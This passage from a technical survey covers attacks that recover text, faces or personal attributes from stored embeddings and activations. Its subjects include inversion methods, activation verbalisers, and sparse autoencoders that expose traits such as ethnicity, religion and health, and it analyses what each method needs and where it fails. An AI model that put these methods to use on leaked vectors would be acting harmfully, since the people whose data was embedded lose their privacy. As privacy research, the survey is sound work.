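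The rate of exact recovery can understate what an attacker learns. Morris and colleagues also attacked clinical notes, a kind of text the vec2text models had not been trained on. The attack reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly, but it recovered the full name in 89% of them, compared with 11% for its first drafts. The names were fictitious replacements for ones the hospital had removed. The test favoured the attacker because the researchers kept only notes containing a name and cut each one to 32 tokens. A vector computed from a whole page summarises much more text in the same few hundred numbers.

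To use Vec2text, an attacker needs the stolen vector, knowledge of which encoder produced it, and enough queries to that encoder to train two models and check every draft. The attacker must train a new pair of models for each encoder. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the vectors disrupts the attack, a defence that a later section examines.

### Attacks that need less access

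An attacker may have a few leaked documents along with their vectors, but no way to query the encoder. *ALGEN* (2025) describes an attack for this case. *LAGO* (2025), which extends it across languages, divides the method into two steps. The attacker first trains a generator that turns vectors from an encoder of their own back into text, using public data. They then find a matrix W that carries the victim's vectors into their own encoder's space. To do this, they embed the leaked texts with their own encoder, stack the resulting vectors as the rows of a matrix E_A, stack the leaked vectors of the same texts as the rows of E_V, and choose W to minimise

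‖E_A − E_V W‖²

Finding W is an ordinary least squares problem, which a computer solves in one step. Multiplying a stolen vector by W gives a vector that the attacker's generator can decode.

With 30 leaked pairs, the reconstructions scored above 20 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original word sequence survives. Even one pair gave partial results, and performance levelled off at about 1,000 pairs. A score of 20 is far from a copy, so a small leak is more likely to expose a text's subject than its details. Raelijohn and colleagues list ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors, but it also needs the matching texts to set up its least-squares problem.

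*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite case, in which the attacker can query the encoder but has no leaked pairs and no time to train an inversion model. A ready-made language model generates candidate sentences, and the attacker's own encoder embeds them. A linear map then estimates where the victim's encoder would place each one, and the attack keeps those that seem closest to the stolen vector. As it proceeds, the attack queries the victim's encoder and uses the new pairs to improve the map. A provider could therefore interrupt this attack by cutting off access to the encoder, but that would not stop someone using ALGEN.

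Vec2text and Zero2Text both have to query the victim's encoder during reconstruction. Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, removes that step. The model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, guided only by the vector. It must first learn how that encoder's vectors correspond to texts, so the attacker still needs examples from the encoder.

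### Translating vectors from an unknown encoder

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs neither matching texts nor access to the encoder. The attacker has a large collection of stolen vectors and knows only the language of the original text, not which encoder produced the vectors. The method, vec2vec, translates the stolen vectors into the space of an encoder that the attacker controls.

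Translation is possible because different encoders arrange texts in similar patterns. Two encoders may give a tax document completely different numbers, but both will probably place it near other tax documents and far from recipes. With enough vectors, software can line up the two arrangements by shape, as someone could match two unlabelled maps of a country by its coastline.

Vec2vec does this with a set of small neural networks. To translate a stolen vector u, it computes

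F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

Here A₁ maps u from the unknown encoder's space to a shared one, T is a network common to both encoders, and B₂ maps the result to the attacker's space. A matching function F₂ translates in the other direction. Training aims to keep F₂(F₁(u)), the vector translated there and back, close to u and to preserve the similarities between vectors. An opposing network is also trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator is trained to make them hard to distinguish. When Jha and colleagues removed individual parts of this training, the translations became nearly useless.

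In tests on batches of 8,192 texts, the translated vector lay closest to the attacker's own vector for the same text 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of encoders. Medical records were harder because the translator had trained on Wikipedia text. For pairs of encoders built on different base networks, the rate ranged from 1% to 60%.

The attacker needs many stolen vectors. For one pair of encoders, 10,000 gave only 1% correct matches, 50,000 gave 81%, and a million gave 92%. Someone who steals only a single person's vector cannot use this method. The experiments were also easier than a real theft in one respect, because the training texts for the two encoders came from the same collection, though no text was used for both.

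Good matching did not always make attributes readable. Jha and colleagues compared the translated vectors of medical records with embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions, and counted an attempt as successful if any of the ten nearest descriptions was correct. Between encoders with different base networks, the attack succeeded for 9% to 36% of records. Without translation it succeeded for 3% to 20%, and with the right encoder it would have succeeded for 76% to 100%. For all six pairs of encoders that shared a base network, translation gave worse results than using the stolen vectors untranslated.

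They also reconstructed texts from the translated vectors of 50 company emails. For the best pair of encoders, a language model judged that 80% of the reconstructions revealed some information from the original, which is a lenient test. In one example, an email to a man named John about the day's trades became a fragment about future transactions and "John G". The fragment reveals a first name and a subject but adds an initial that may be wrong.

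| Attack | Queries to the victim's encoder | Leaked texts with their vectors | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text | For training and in every round | None, if queries are available | Two models trained for that encoder |
| Xiao's diffusion model | None during reconstruction | Many training pairs, from queries or a leak | A model trained for that encoder |
| ALGEN | None, if pairs have leaked | 1 to 1,000 | The attacker's own encoder and a generator trained for it |
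| Zero2Text | Throughout the attack | None | The attacker's own encoder and a language model |
| Vec2vec | None | None | Tens of thousands of stolen vectors and the attacker's own encoder |

### Recovery rates for recent commercial encoders

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and compared them with GTR-base. They attacked 800 texts in each of five categories. Every text was 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a search query. The table gives the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

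| Text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The attack used at most five rounds of correction and followed a single draft, so these percentages are not comparable with the 92% reported in 2023. An attacker who used more rounds or drafts might recover more. Training the two models needed to attack text-embedding-3-small took about 60 hours on five GPUs.

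Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often sensitive attributes could be recovered, and they warn against reading these figures as such rates. The health-related texts were prompts containing words such as "symptom" or "doctor", from a public collection of instructions rather than patients' records. Many probably follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of…", which may make them easier to reconstruct. Asking about a disease also doesn't establish that the person has it.

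The reconstructions that were not exact still closely resembled the originals. For health-related instructions and the OpenAI encoder, the average similarity score was 97.9 out of 100. But a reconstruction can score very well and still miss the one word the attacker cares about, the name of the disease. Elaasar and Lopes also did not test how well the attack does with the wrong vector or no vector. Guessing is very unlikely to produce hundreds of exact matches, but a model familiar with such questions might write similar ones without learning much from the vector.

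### Faces from templates

Images were the first target of inversion research. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered pictures, with some loss, from the final outputs of image classifiers. Face templates are vulnerable to the same approach. An attacker with access to the encoder computes templates for public photographs, then trains an image generator to turn each template back into its photograph. The attacker can then use the generator to produce an image of a face from a stolen template.

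The reconstructed picture can be useful to the attacker even if it isn't a good likeness. If its template is close enough to the stolen one, the recognition system will accept it as the same person, and the attacker might then use it to impersonate that person.

The picture needs more careful interpretation when it is used as evidence about attributes. Terhörst and colleagues' probes could read age, beards and glasses from templates, so a generator has some information to draw on. But a picture of a face, unlike a sentence, can't leave out details such as hair colour and complexion. When the template doesn't determine these details, the generator supplies whatever was common in its training photographs, and the viewer cannot tell which details came from the template. The same uncertainty affects researchers who use face generators to check edited templates.

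### Models that describe a vector in words

Another approach is to ask a language model questions about a vector. *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this with embeddings of clinical-trial abstracts. A small network, called an adapter, converts an embedding into input for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which can process it alongside text. A user can then ask for the abstract itself, its methods section, a plain-language summary, or five differences between two trials.

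ctELM works on stored embeddings. To build it, Ondov and colleagues embedded about 190,000 published abstracts with an open encoder, then trained the adapter and the language model on up to 1.2 million examples. An attacker would need access to the encoder and a large collection of similar documents. Ondov and colleagues regard tools of this kind as specific to one collection, and don't know how well ctELM would work even on clinical notes.

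ctELM reconstructs abstracts that average 304 tokens, longer than the texts vec2text was designed for. The embeddings of its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of up to 0.87 with those of the originals, compared with 0.77 for a version of vec2text that the researchers retrained on full abstracts. This score measures closeness in meaning, so a reconstruction could score well while getting the number of patients or the drug's dose wrong.

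Most other tools for describing vectors, called verbalisers, work on activations. An activation is the vector inside a language model at one token and one layer while the model processes a text. Patchscopes, one of the earlier methods, inserts an activation into a language model and prompts the model to describe the activation's content, which requires no special training. LatentQA and Activation Oracle train a model to answer questions about activations. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV, 2026), one language model describes the activations of several others, with a separate adapter for each.

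A thief who copies an ordinary vector database gets no activations, so cannot apply these tools as they stand. But a hospital that kept last-token vectors like those in Liu and colleagues' study would be storing activations. UAV can train on saved activations without keeping the original model in memory. Its adapter still needs texts paired with activations from the same model and layer, which are easy to make if the model is open. The version of LatentQA that Li and colleagues test below takes the activations of every token in the text, so a single stored vector isn't enough.

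### One technique under two names

UAV's training begins with input inversion, in which the adapter learns to reconstruct a text from an activation. The system learns to answer questions only after this stage. The UAV paper presents input inversion as a way to align two models. Security researchers would call a system that reconstructs private text from a stored vector an inversion attack.

The resemblance is closer still in De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. They train a language model to take a vector from inside another model and write a text that makes the other model produce a similar vector. The score for a text x and a target vector v is

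s(v, x) = the largest cos(v, h_t(x)) over the tokens t of x

where h_t(x) is the activation at token t. Vec2text maximises the same quantity, with the encoder's single output vector in place of the activations. Vec2text consults the encoder during the attack, whereas De Schamphelaere and colleagues use the comparison mainly as a reward during training.

The method is used to find out what a direction inside a model represents, including directions that no text produced. It requires the model's weights, which are available for an open encoder. It could not be run on vectors from a commercial encoder that only returns outputs.

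Advances in interpreting embeddings can easily become advances in attacking them, and vice versa. Ondov and colleagues trace ctELM to research on understanding embedding spaces, compare it mainly with vec2text, and present its better reconstructions as a gain in transparency. Someone worried about stored embeddings could read the same result as a stronger attack.

### Descriptions that come from the describer

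When a verbaliser gets a diagnosis wrong, it may produce a fluent sentence giving a named person an illness they don't have, whereas a probe outputs a number. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, measured how often verbalisers make such errors. They wrote 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, each stating a name, age, sex, complaint and clinical finding, and ran them through Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested whether verbalisers could recover these facts from the last token's activation.

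Zhao and colleagues compared three existing verbalisers with their own system, AVPO, which reconstructs the text and passes it to a separate model that answers questions about it. They trained AVPO in two stages, first to copy texts and then to prefer reconstructions that preserve the answers to questions about the original text.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Sex | Complaint |
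|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 11% |
| UAV | 8% | 87% | 32% | 100% | 46% |
| Activation Oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% | 52% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% | 50% |
| AVPO, first stage | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% | 38% |
| AVPO, second stage | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% | 51% |

The three existing verbalisers identified patients' sex almost perfectly and got the complaint right about half the time. They also gave a name for nearly every patient, and at least nine in ten of those names were wrong. A user could not tell from the wording that the sex was more reliable than the name. AVPO invented far fewer names because it usually didn't give one. Its second stage of training improved its descriptions of the complaint but reduced its accuracy on sex to 70%, no better than answering without the vector.

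Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, investigated where verbalisers' answers come from. In one standard test, the verbaliser receives activations from a text about a country, for example, and must name its currency. LatentQA averaged 64% across six such tasks. The same language model scored 64% when it received the original text and no activations. Li and colleagues also reconstructed the text from the activations and put the questions to a model that saw only the reconstruction. When they used activations from every token, this method matched LatentQA on most tasks.

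These results are discouraging for interpretability researchers, because a verbaliser that only recovers the input and generates its answer from general knowledge reveals nothing about how the model under study works. The same behaviour is a success for an attacker, who wants the input. The attack becomes unreliable when the input doesn't contain the answer and the verbaliser generates one anyway.

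To test whether a verbaliser reads attributes from a vector or guesses them from a name, Li and colleagues trained a language model on biographies of made-up people and asked the verbaliser LatentQA about them. When each person's attributes fitted the apparent origin of their name, LatentQA gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, so that names no longer hinted at countries, its accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers fitted the old, stereotyped attributes better than the new ones. LatentQA was recovering the name and guessing the rest, so an attacker who used it to learn people's nationalities would get assumptions based on their names.

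Li and colleagues then invented people with made-up names and attributes, and taught these facts to both the model under study and the verbaliser. LatentQA now answered correctly 24% of the time on average across six attributes, about the same as a logistic regression on the activations (25%). It still averaged 27% when only the verbaliser had learned the facts, so that score could not have depended on what the model under study knew. These experiments used fairly small language models and invented trivia such as favourite drinks, but they give no sign that the verbaliser extracted attributes better than an ordinary probe.

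Reconstruction attacks have the same weakness, because a reconstruction can be plausible without describing a real document. Ondov and colleagues averaged the embeddings of random pairs of trials to see what ctELM would do with vectors that no document had produced. Two medically trained team members then tried to tell the resulting abstracts from real ones, and chose wrongly in 44% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

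One check is to repeat the attack without the vector or with another person's vector. Tragoudaras and colleagues compared the probability their attack model assigned to hidden names and places when it had the sentence's embedding and when it did not. If the probability is the same, the embedding contributed nothing.

An attacker who has the encoder can also embed the reconstruction and compare the result with the stolen vector. De Schamphelaere and colleagues consider this check an advantage of their method over verbal descriptions. The check catches gross inventions but can miss the details that matter most. In the vec2text experiments on 81-token passages, the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals, but only 8% were exact. To settle an uncertain word, such as the name of a disease, the attacker could apply Zhu and colleagues' candidate matching to versions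 of the reconstruction that differ only in that word.

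## Finding attributes nobody listed with sparse autoencoders

An attacker can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find attributes that nobody thought to probe for, without reconstructing and reading every text. The SAE learns thousands of recurring directions from a collection of unlabeled vectors. A person or a language model then works out what each direction represents.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

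SAEs rest on the hypothesis that encoders represent more traits than their vectors have dimensions. A vector of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, yet faces differ in far more than 512 ways. Because any one face shows only a few of these traits, an encoder can give each trait its own direction and let the directions of traits that seldom occur together overlap a little. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. If encoders work this way, every vector is roughly the sum of a few directions from a long list, and software can try to recover the list.

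An SAE has a small encoder of its own, which turns an embedding v into a sparse code z:

z = TopK(W(v − b))

Here b is a learned vector that serves as a common starting point, and W has one row of weights per feature, so W(v − b) gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The code may have 8,192 entries, of which only 32 or so differ from zero. The SAE's decoder then rebuilds the embedding from the features that remain:

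v̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is one feature's direction in the original space, and the m directions together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights, the directions and b to minimise the reconstruction loss, averaged over all the vectors:

loss = ‖v − v̂‖²

The loss doesn't mention sex, age or illness. A direction enters the dictionary because it helps to rebuild many vectors from few parts.

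Suppose each vector has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the weights equal the directions, b be zero and k be 1. For the vector (1.2, 1.6), the features score 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. TopK keeps only the third, and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the vector exactly. The first two directions together could also rebuild it, but the limit of one feature forces the SAE to learn a separate direction for a pattern that occurs often.

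Many recent SAEs use a variant called BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of vectors. A complicated vector can then use more features than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch limit, so the SAE can process one vector at a time. Other SAEs have no fixed limit, and their training loss penalizes the total strength of the active features.

### Text embeddings

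O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, were among the first to apply SAEs to text embeddings. They embedded about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer-science abstracts with text-embedding-3-small, the OpenAI encoder that Elaasar and Lopes later attacked. Their main SAEs had 3,072 to 9,216 features.

To name a feature, they gave a language model the five abstracts on which it was most active and some on which it was inactive, and asked for a label. They then gave a second model only the label and asked it to rate how likely the feature was to be active on each of six other abstracts, three of which did activate it. The median correlation between the ratings and whether the feature was active was between 0.85 and 0.98 for astronomy and between 0.65 and 0.71 for computer science, depending on the SAE. This test is fairly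 lenient, since a label that is too broad can still separate the three active abstracts from three random ones. The labels are also based on the abstracts that activate each feature most strongly, and a feature may mean something else when it is weakly active.

Besides scientific topics, the dictionaries contained features for humorous writing and for criticism of scientific theories. Someone listing attributes to probe for in astronomy abstracts would probably not have included either.

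In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) tested whether people could understand a vector from its features. They trained SAEs on embeddings of 8.8 million web passages and had a language model describe each feature. When shown the descriptions and strengths of a vector's active features, people picked the matching passage from ten options 94.3% of the time. The other nine passages were random, so a rough idea of the topic was usually enough. For a passage on prices and wages in the 1960s, the strongest features concerned financial benchmarks of that decade, incomes and fashion. An attacker who read these descriptions would learn the subject of the passage but none of its figures.

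When Park and colleagues raised the number of active features from 32 to 128, the rebuilt vectors missed less of the variation in the originals (11% instead of 19%), but the features became harder to interpret. Given nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that did not, a language model found the odd one out 86% of the time with 32 active features and 76% with 128. An SAE that preserves faint attributes may therefore make them hard to identify.

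A list of features can also reveal connections between attributes. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, hid ten artificial texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian writing full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They searched for pairs of features that often occurred together even though their descriptions had little in common. This search recovered the planted combinations, while a language model given the same texts found them only some of the time. In a set of internet comments, features for offensive language tended to occur with features for race, gender and religion. The SAE in these experiments takes as input a language model's activations as the model processes the original text, so someone who has only stored embeddings could not use it.

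### Customer profiles and medical scans

In user embeddings, the features describe people's habits. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, a study from Amazon, give a reason to expect an SAE to find them. If a shopper's vector u is the average of the vectors of everything they bought, and their purchases reflect a few habits, then

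u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

where each d is the average vector of the purchases typical of one habit, and each w is that habit's share of the shopper's purchases. Someone whose orders are 70% those of a dog lover and 30% those of a new parent has a vector close to 0.7 times the first direction plus 0.3 times the second. An SAE looks for exactly this kind of sum. The formula is only a plausible approximation for profiles computed by a transformer.

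Kozaczuk and colleagues tested the idea on 100,000 invented shoppers with 75 known habits. SAEs recovered most of the habits at every vector size they tried, from 16 to 128 dimensions. On two real datasets, a language model named each feature by comparing the histories of users with and without it. They could then retrieve matching users from a plain-language description, even though the embeddings had never been trained on text. They present this as a way to find audiences, but someone with stolen profiles could search for new parents in the same way.

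The naming step requires some users' histories, which stolen vectors don't include. A thief would have to obtain a sample of histories or run the encoder on histories from elsewhere.

There is also some doubt about how much SAEs discover. Kozaczuk and colleagues cite recent experiments on language-model activations in which SAEs with random, untrained directions sometimes did as well as fully trained ones. Training did help on the invented shoppers, at least with dictionaries of moderate size. Nobody can repeat that check on real customers, because their true habits are unknown. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) also reports meaningful features, arranged from broad to narrow, in the user and item vectors of a recommendation system.

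The same method works on medical images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI images. A language model described the features, which let the researchers retrieve images using written descriptions. Ten features recovered up to 87.8% of the full embeddings' performance on other tasks, which suggests that a short, readable list can capture much of the useful content of a scan's embedding.

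### Speaker embeddings

Features from voice recordings have been harder to interpret. Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, trained SAEs on about 1.1 million speaker embeddings of 192 numbers each, from the customer-support calls of about 29,000 people. They tried to name each feature by listening to recordings that shared it, but usually could hear nothing in common. They therefore labelled some recordings by hand and used logistic regression on the sparse codes to find the features that best detected Spanish and hold music. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines compressed speech, also starts from a chosen attribute, accent. An attacker who has to choose an attribute and label recordings for it loses the main advantage of an SAE, which is that it needs no labels.

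In an SAE with 200 features, the Spanish feature flagged 95.5% of the Spanish recordings, and 99.2% of the recordings it flagged were in Spanish. Pluth and colleagues report that 91% of the false alarms seemed to be native Spanish speakers talking in English. That figure presumably comes from a larger pool than the test set, which had 400 recordings in each language and would produce only about three false alarms at these rates. It suggests that the feature responds to accent as well as language, so it may hint at a caller's background even when the call is in English. Pluth and colleagues treated the recordings as private but wrote that "the embeddings contain no private information", which is hard to reconcile with this result.

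When Pluth and colleagues enlarged the dictionary to 300 features, the Spanish feature split into one for men and one for women. Nobody had trained the SAE to identify sex, and the researchers had left gender out of their tests because the people labelling the recordings found it hard to judge. None of the SAEs had a feature for English, the language of most of the calls. The researchers suggest that English acts as the default and that the Spanish feature marks a departure from it. If other collections follow this pattern, SAEs will tend to single out members of minorities.

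Voices are difficult, perhaps partly because pitch, pace and emotion vary continuously, while an SAE works best with traits that are either present or absent. *LISE* (2026) argues that a large sparse dictionary scatters such qualities across many weakly active features, and instead uses only 5 to 50 components.

### Face templates and FaceMINT

People can check the SAE features of a face encoder by looking at photographs. In *FaceMINT*, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues present a public software library that includes pretrained SAEs for face-recognition encoders. They demonstrate it on two encoders, AdaFace and SwinFace, with templates from Glint360K, a very large public collection of face photographs. Each SAE has 65,536 features, and one training run takes about two hours on a single graphics card.

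That is far too many features to inspect by hand. Rot and colleagues sampled 200 from each SAE, choosing features that were active on hundreds or thousands of photographs. Rarer features often represented a single person, and most very common ones had no visible theme. Two examiners independently looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated each feature most strongly, and accepted an interpretation only when they agreed.

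Rot and colleagues named features for infants, bald white men, Arab headdress, overweight people and the bindi, a mark that some South Asian women wear on the forehead, among others. Some of these suggest a person's religion, ethnicity or health. They then asked 89 people to describe in their own words what the photographs for each of 11 features had in common. The table gives results for six of the features, and the variety among the 256 photographs that activated each one most strongly.

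| Feature | Survey answers that agreed with the researchers | Different people in the 256 photographs | Most photographs of one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | 97.7% | 122 | 8 |
| Young male Asians | 95.5% | 50 | 47 |
| Bindi | 88.8% | 41 | 92 |
| Overweight | 59.6% | 87 | 31 |
| Squinting | 24.7% | 170 | 8 |
| Large forehead | 16.9% | 233 | 5 |

The survey confirms that many of the themes are real, though Rot and colleagues recruited respondents from their own research groups and social circles. The last two columns warrant some caution, since more than a third of the strongest bindi photographs show the same person and that feature may partly represent her face. To check, Rot and colleagues edited the bindi out of 62 photographs. The feature's average strength fell from 1.73 to 0.39, so most of it depends on the mark. When they removed baseball caps from 16 photographs, the cap feature's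 strength fell from 1.52 to zero.

### Searching templates with a phrase

FaceMINT's users look at a feature and then name it. In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) automated the reverse, so that the user describes a concept in plain words and the software finds the feature. They trained an SAE for each of four face encoders on about 17 million templates from Glint360K. Each SAE has 8,192 features, with an average of 32 active at a time. Training takes about 20 minutes on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, after which SCOUT can process a new concept in less than five minutes.

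The search has four steps:

1. The user writes three phrases that fit the concept and three that don't. For baldness, Todorov and colleagues' phrases included "hairless head" and "visible scalp" on one side and "thick hair" on the other.
2. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, rates the photographs in the collection. SCOUT keeps the 1,024 that fit the concept best and the 1,024 that fit it worst.
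3. SCOUT gives every feature a selectivity score and keeps the ten highest.
4. For each of the ten, SCOUT takes the 10,000 photographs on which the feature is most active, each of a different person. It discards the feature unless CLIP assigns the concept to at least 80% of them.

Selectivity is the difference between two rates:

S = r⁺ − r⁻

where r⁺ is the share of the positive photographs on which the feature is active, and r⁻ is the share of the negative ones. Suppose a feature is active on 700 of the 1,024 positive photographs and 40 of the 1,024 negative ones. The rates are 0.684 and 0.039, and S is about 0.64. A feature that ignores the concept scores about 0, and one that is active on every positive photograph and no negative one scores 1.

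The fourth step is necessary because a selective feature may represent something else. For example, bald people in photographs are mostly older men, so a feature for older men could score well for baldness against photographs of people with thick hair. But its 10,000 strongest photographs would include many older men with hair, so it would fail the 80% test.

The five-minute figure must leave out some preparation. Rating 17 million photographs in five minutes would mean processing nearly 57,000 a second, far more than CLIP can manage on one such card, so Todorov and colleagues had presumably run the photographs through CLIP beforehand. Computing the templates also takes time. But someone has to do this work only once for each collection and encoder, after which each new concept takes little computation.

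SCOUT needs no labels, but the user has to think of the concept first. FaceMINT's approach is closer to finding attributes nobody listed, but it takes much more human effort. An attacker could combine the two by browsing features for ideas and then searching for related concepts by phrase.

### What an attacker would need

To use SCOUT's method on stolen templates, an attacker would need the encoder that produced them and a public collection of face photographs, but not attribute labels or the photographs behind the stolen templates. They would embed the public photographs, train an SAE on their templates and use CLIP to find the feature for a concept. For some encoders, they might be able to download one of FaceMINT's SAEs instead of training their own. They would then run the stolen templates through the SAE, which takes a single matrix multiplication, and list the people for whom the feature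 is active.

Todorov and colleagues built SCOUT to edit and analyse templates, and did not measure attribute inference on leaked ones. The selectivity score is a poor substitute because it compares the clearest examples of a concept with the clearest counterexamples. Most people in a stolen database would fall in between, where the feature would probably be less accurate. Rare attributes would also be a problem, as they are for probes. At the rates in the worked example, if 2% of people had the attribute, only about 26% of those on the attacker's list would have it.

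SCOUT also depends on CLIP's ratings. These are a reasonable guide to traits visible in a photograph, such as baldness or glasses. If an attacker typed in a religion or a political party, CLIP would still rank the photographs, probably by clothing and stereotype. A feature that matched the stereotype could pass the 80% test, because the test uses CLIP again and doesn't check the actual religion or party of the people in the photographs.

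SCOUT's SAEs also lose much of each template. The rebuilt templates had an average cosine similarity of only 0.77 to 0.83 with the originals, compared with almost 1 for FaceMINT's much larger SAEs. Todorov and colleagues accepted this loss because they wanted a dictionary that was quick to search, but an attacker would miss any attribute in the lost part. SCOUT needs fewer labels because it uses CLIP's ratings, but an attacker could use the same ratings to train an ordinary probe.

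### Leakage from stored sparse codes

Some organisations may store sparse codes, since they make efficient search indexes. Park and colleagues built an index that keeps an average of 23 to 65 active features per passage, and *Latent Terms* (2026) uses SAEs to turn embeddings into a vocabulary for conventional keyword search. A code records which features are active (their positions) and how strongly (their values). Protecting or deleting only the values may not be enough, because the positions may also reveal attributes.

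*A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) found that most of the leakage comes from the positions of the active units. It studied systems in which a device runs the first layers of an image network and sends the most active 5% of the resulting units to a server. The attacker trains a decoder on similar photographs, reconstructs a face from what the device sent, and uses face recognition to identify the person among 211 people. The table shows how often the first match was correct.

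| What the attacker sees | Correct first match |
|---|---|
| All units, with their values | 38.4% |
| The top 5%, with positions and values | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 24.5% |
| The same values in random positions | 1.1% |
| Guessing | 0.47% |

Deleting every value therefore made almost no difference, although the positions take up only about a quarter of the data sent, by Hoefler and colleagues' formula. The attack still succeeded 20.8% of the time when the decoder had never seen photographs of the 211 people.

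These figures do not carry over directly to SAE codes. The units in an image network keep a rough map of the picture, so the positions of the active units partly show where things are. The features of an SAE trained on templates have no such layout. But there are about 2²⁹⁸ ways to choose 32 active features out of 8,192, which is easily enough combinations for the positions to distinguish people. Once someone has named the features, the positions also reveal attributes directly. If one feature represents the bindi and is active in an entry, that suggests the person wore one, even if the store doesn't record how strongly the feature was active.

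## Whether sparse autoencoders reveal more than ordinary classifiers

To find out what a sparse autoencoder adds to an attack, we have to compare two attackers with the same stolen vectors, labels and computing time, only one of whom has a sparse autoencoder.

### What a sparse code cannot add

An SAE computes its code z from the vector v and from nothing else about the person. Let A be the attribute and I(A; v) the mutual information between the two, which measures how much knowing v reduces uncertainty about A. Then

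I(A; z) ≤ I(A; v)

An attacker who has an embedding vector can compute its sparse autoencoder code and then run any attack that works on the code. The best possible attack on the vectors is therefore at least as good as the best possible attack on the codes. In practice the code usually loses some information, since the autoencoder reconstructs each vector imperfectly.

Real attackers have limited labels and may fall far short of the best possible attack, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could still help them. With 20 labelled people and embeddings of 768 numbers, a linear probe can fit almost any assignment of labels perfectly, so the labels barely constrain its direction. If one of an SAE's 8,192 features matched the attribute exactly, the attacker would only have to find that feature. Twenty labels would be enough if every other feature had an independent 50% chance of agreeing with each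 label, because the expected number of wrong features that agreed with all 20 would be 8,191/2²⁰, or less than 0.01.

Real features are harder to tell apart. Most are inactive on most vectors, so they match nearly all the negative labels, and there may be no feature that matches the attribute well. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether an SAE reduces the number of labels required. An SAE could also save effort or remove the need to think of the attribute in advance.

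### 113 tests on language-model activations

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reduce the number of labelled examples a classifier needs. They assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They ran each text through the language model Gemma-2-9B and kept one middle layer's activation at the last token. They trained ordinary probes directly on these activations, and SAE probes on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The SAEs were ready-made and had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million features.

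They expected SAEs to help most under difficult conditions, which resemble those that attackers face:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Attacker in a similar position |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | Someone who knows the attribute for only a few people |
| Imbalance | From 5% to 95% of examples positive | Someone looking for an uncommon attribute |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped at random | Someone relying on guessed or outdated labels |
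| Shifted data | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, in eight tasks | Someone who trains on public data and attacks a private store |

In their main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner choosing among five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. For each task, the practitioner picked the method that did best on validation data and applied it to a separate test set. The researchers then repeated this with SAE probes added to the options. This procedure prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs, reporting whichever scored best on the test set, and crediting SAEs for a result that was partly luck.

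With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower test scores because a method sometimes scores best on the validation data by chance. With few examples or unbalanced classes, the practitioner chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but the average score did not improve at any training-set size or class ratio. Validation scores would mislead when labels are wrong or the data has shifted, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those two settings. Logistic regression did better on average in both.

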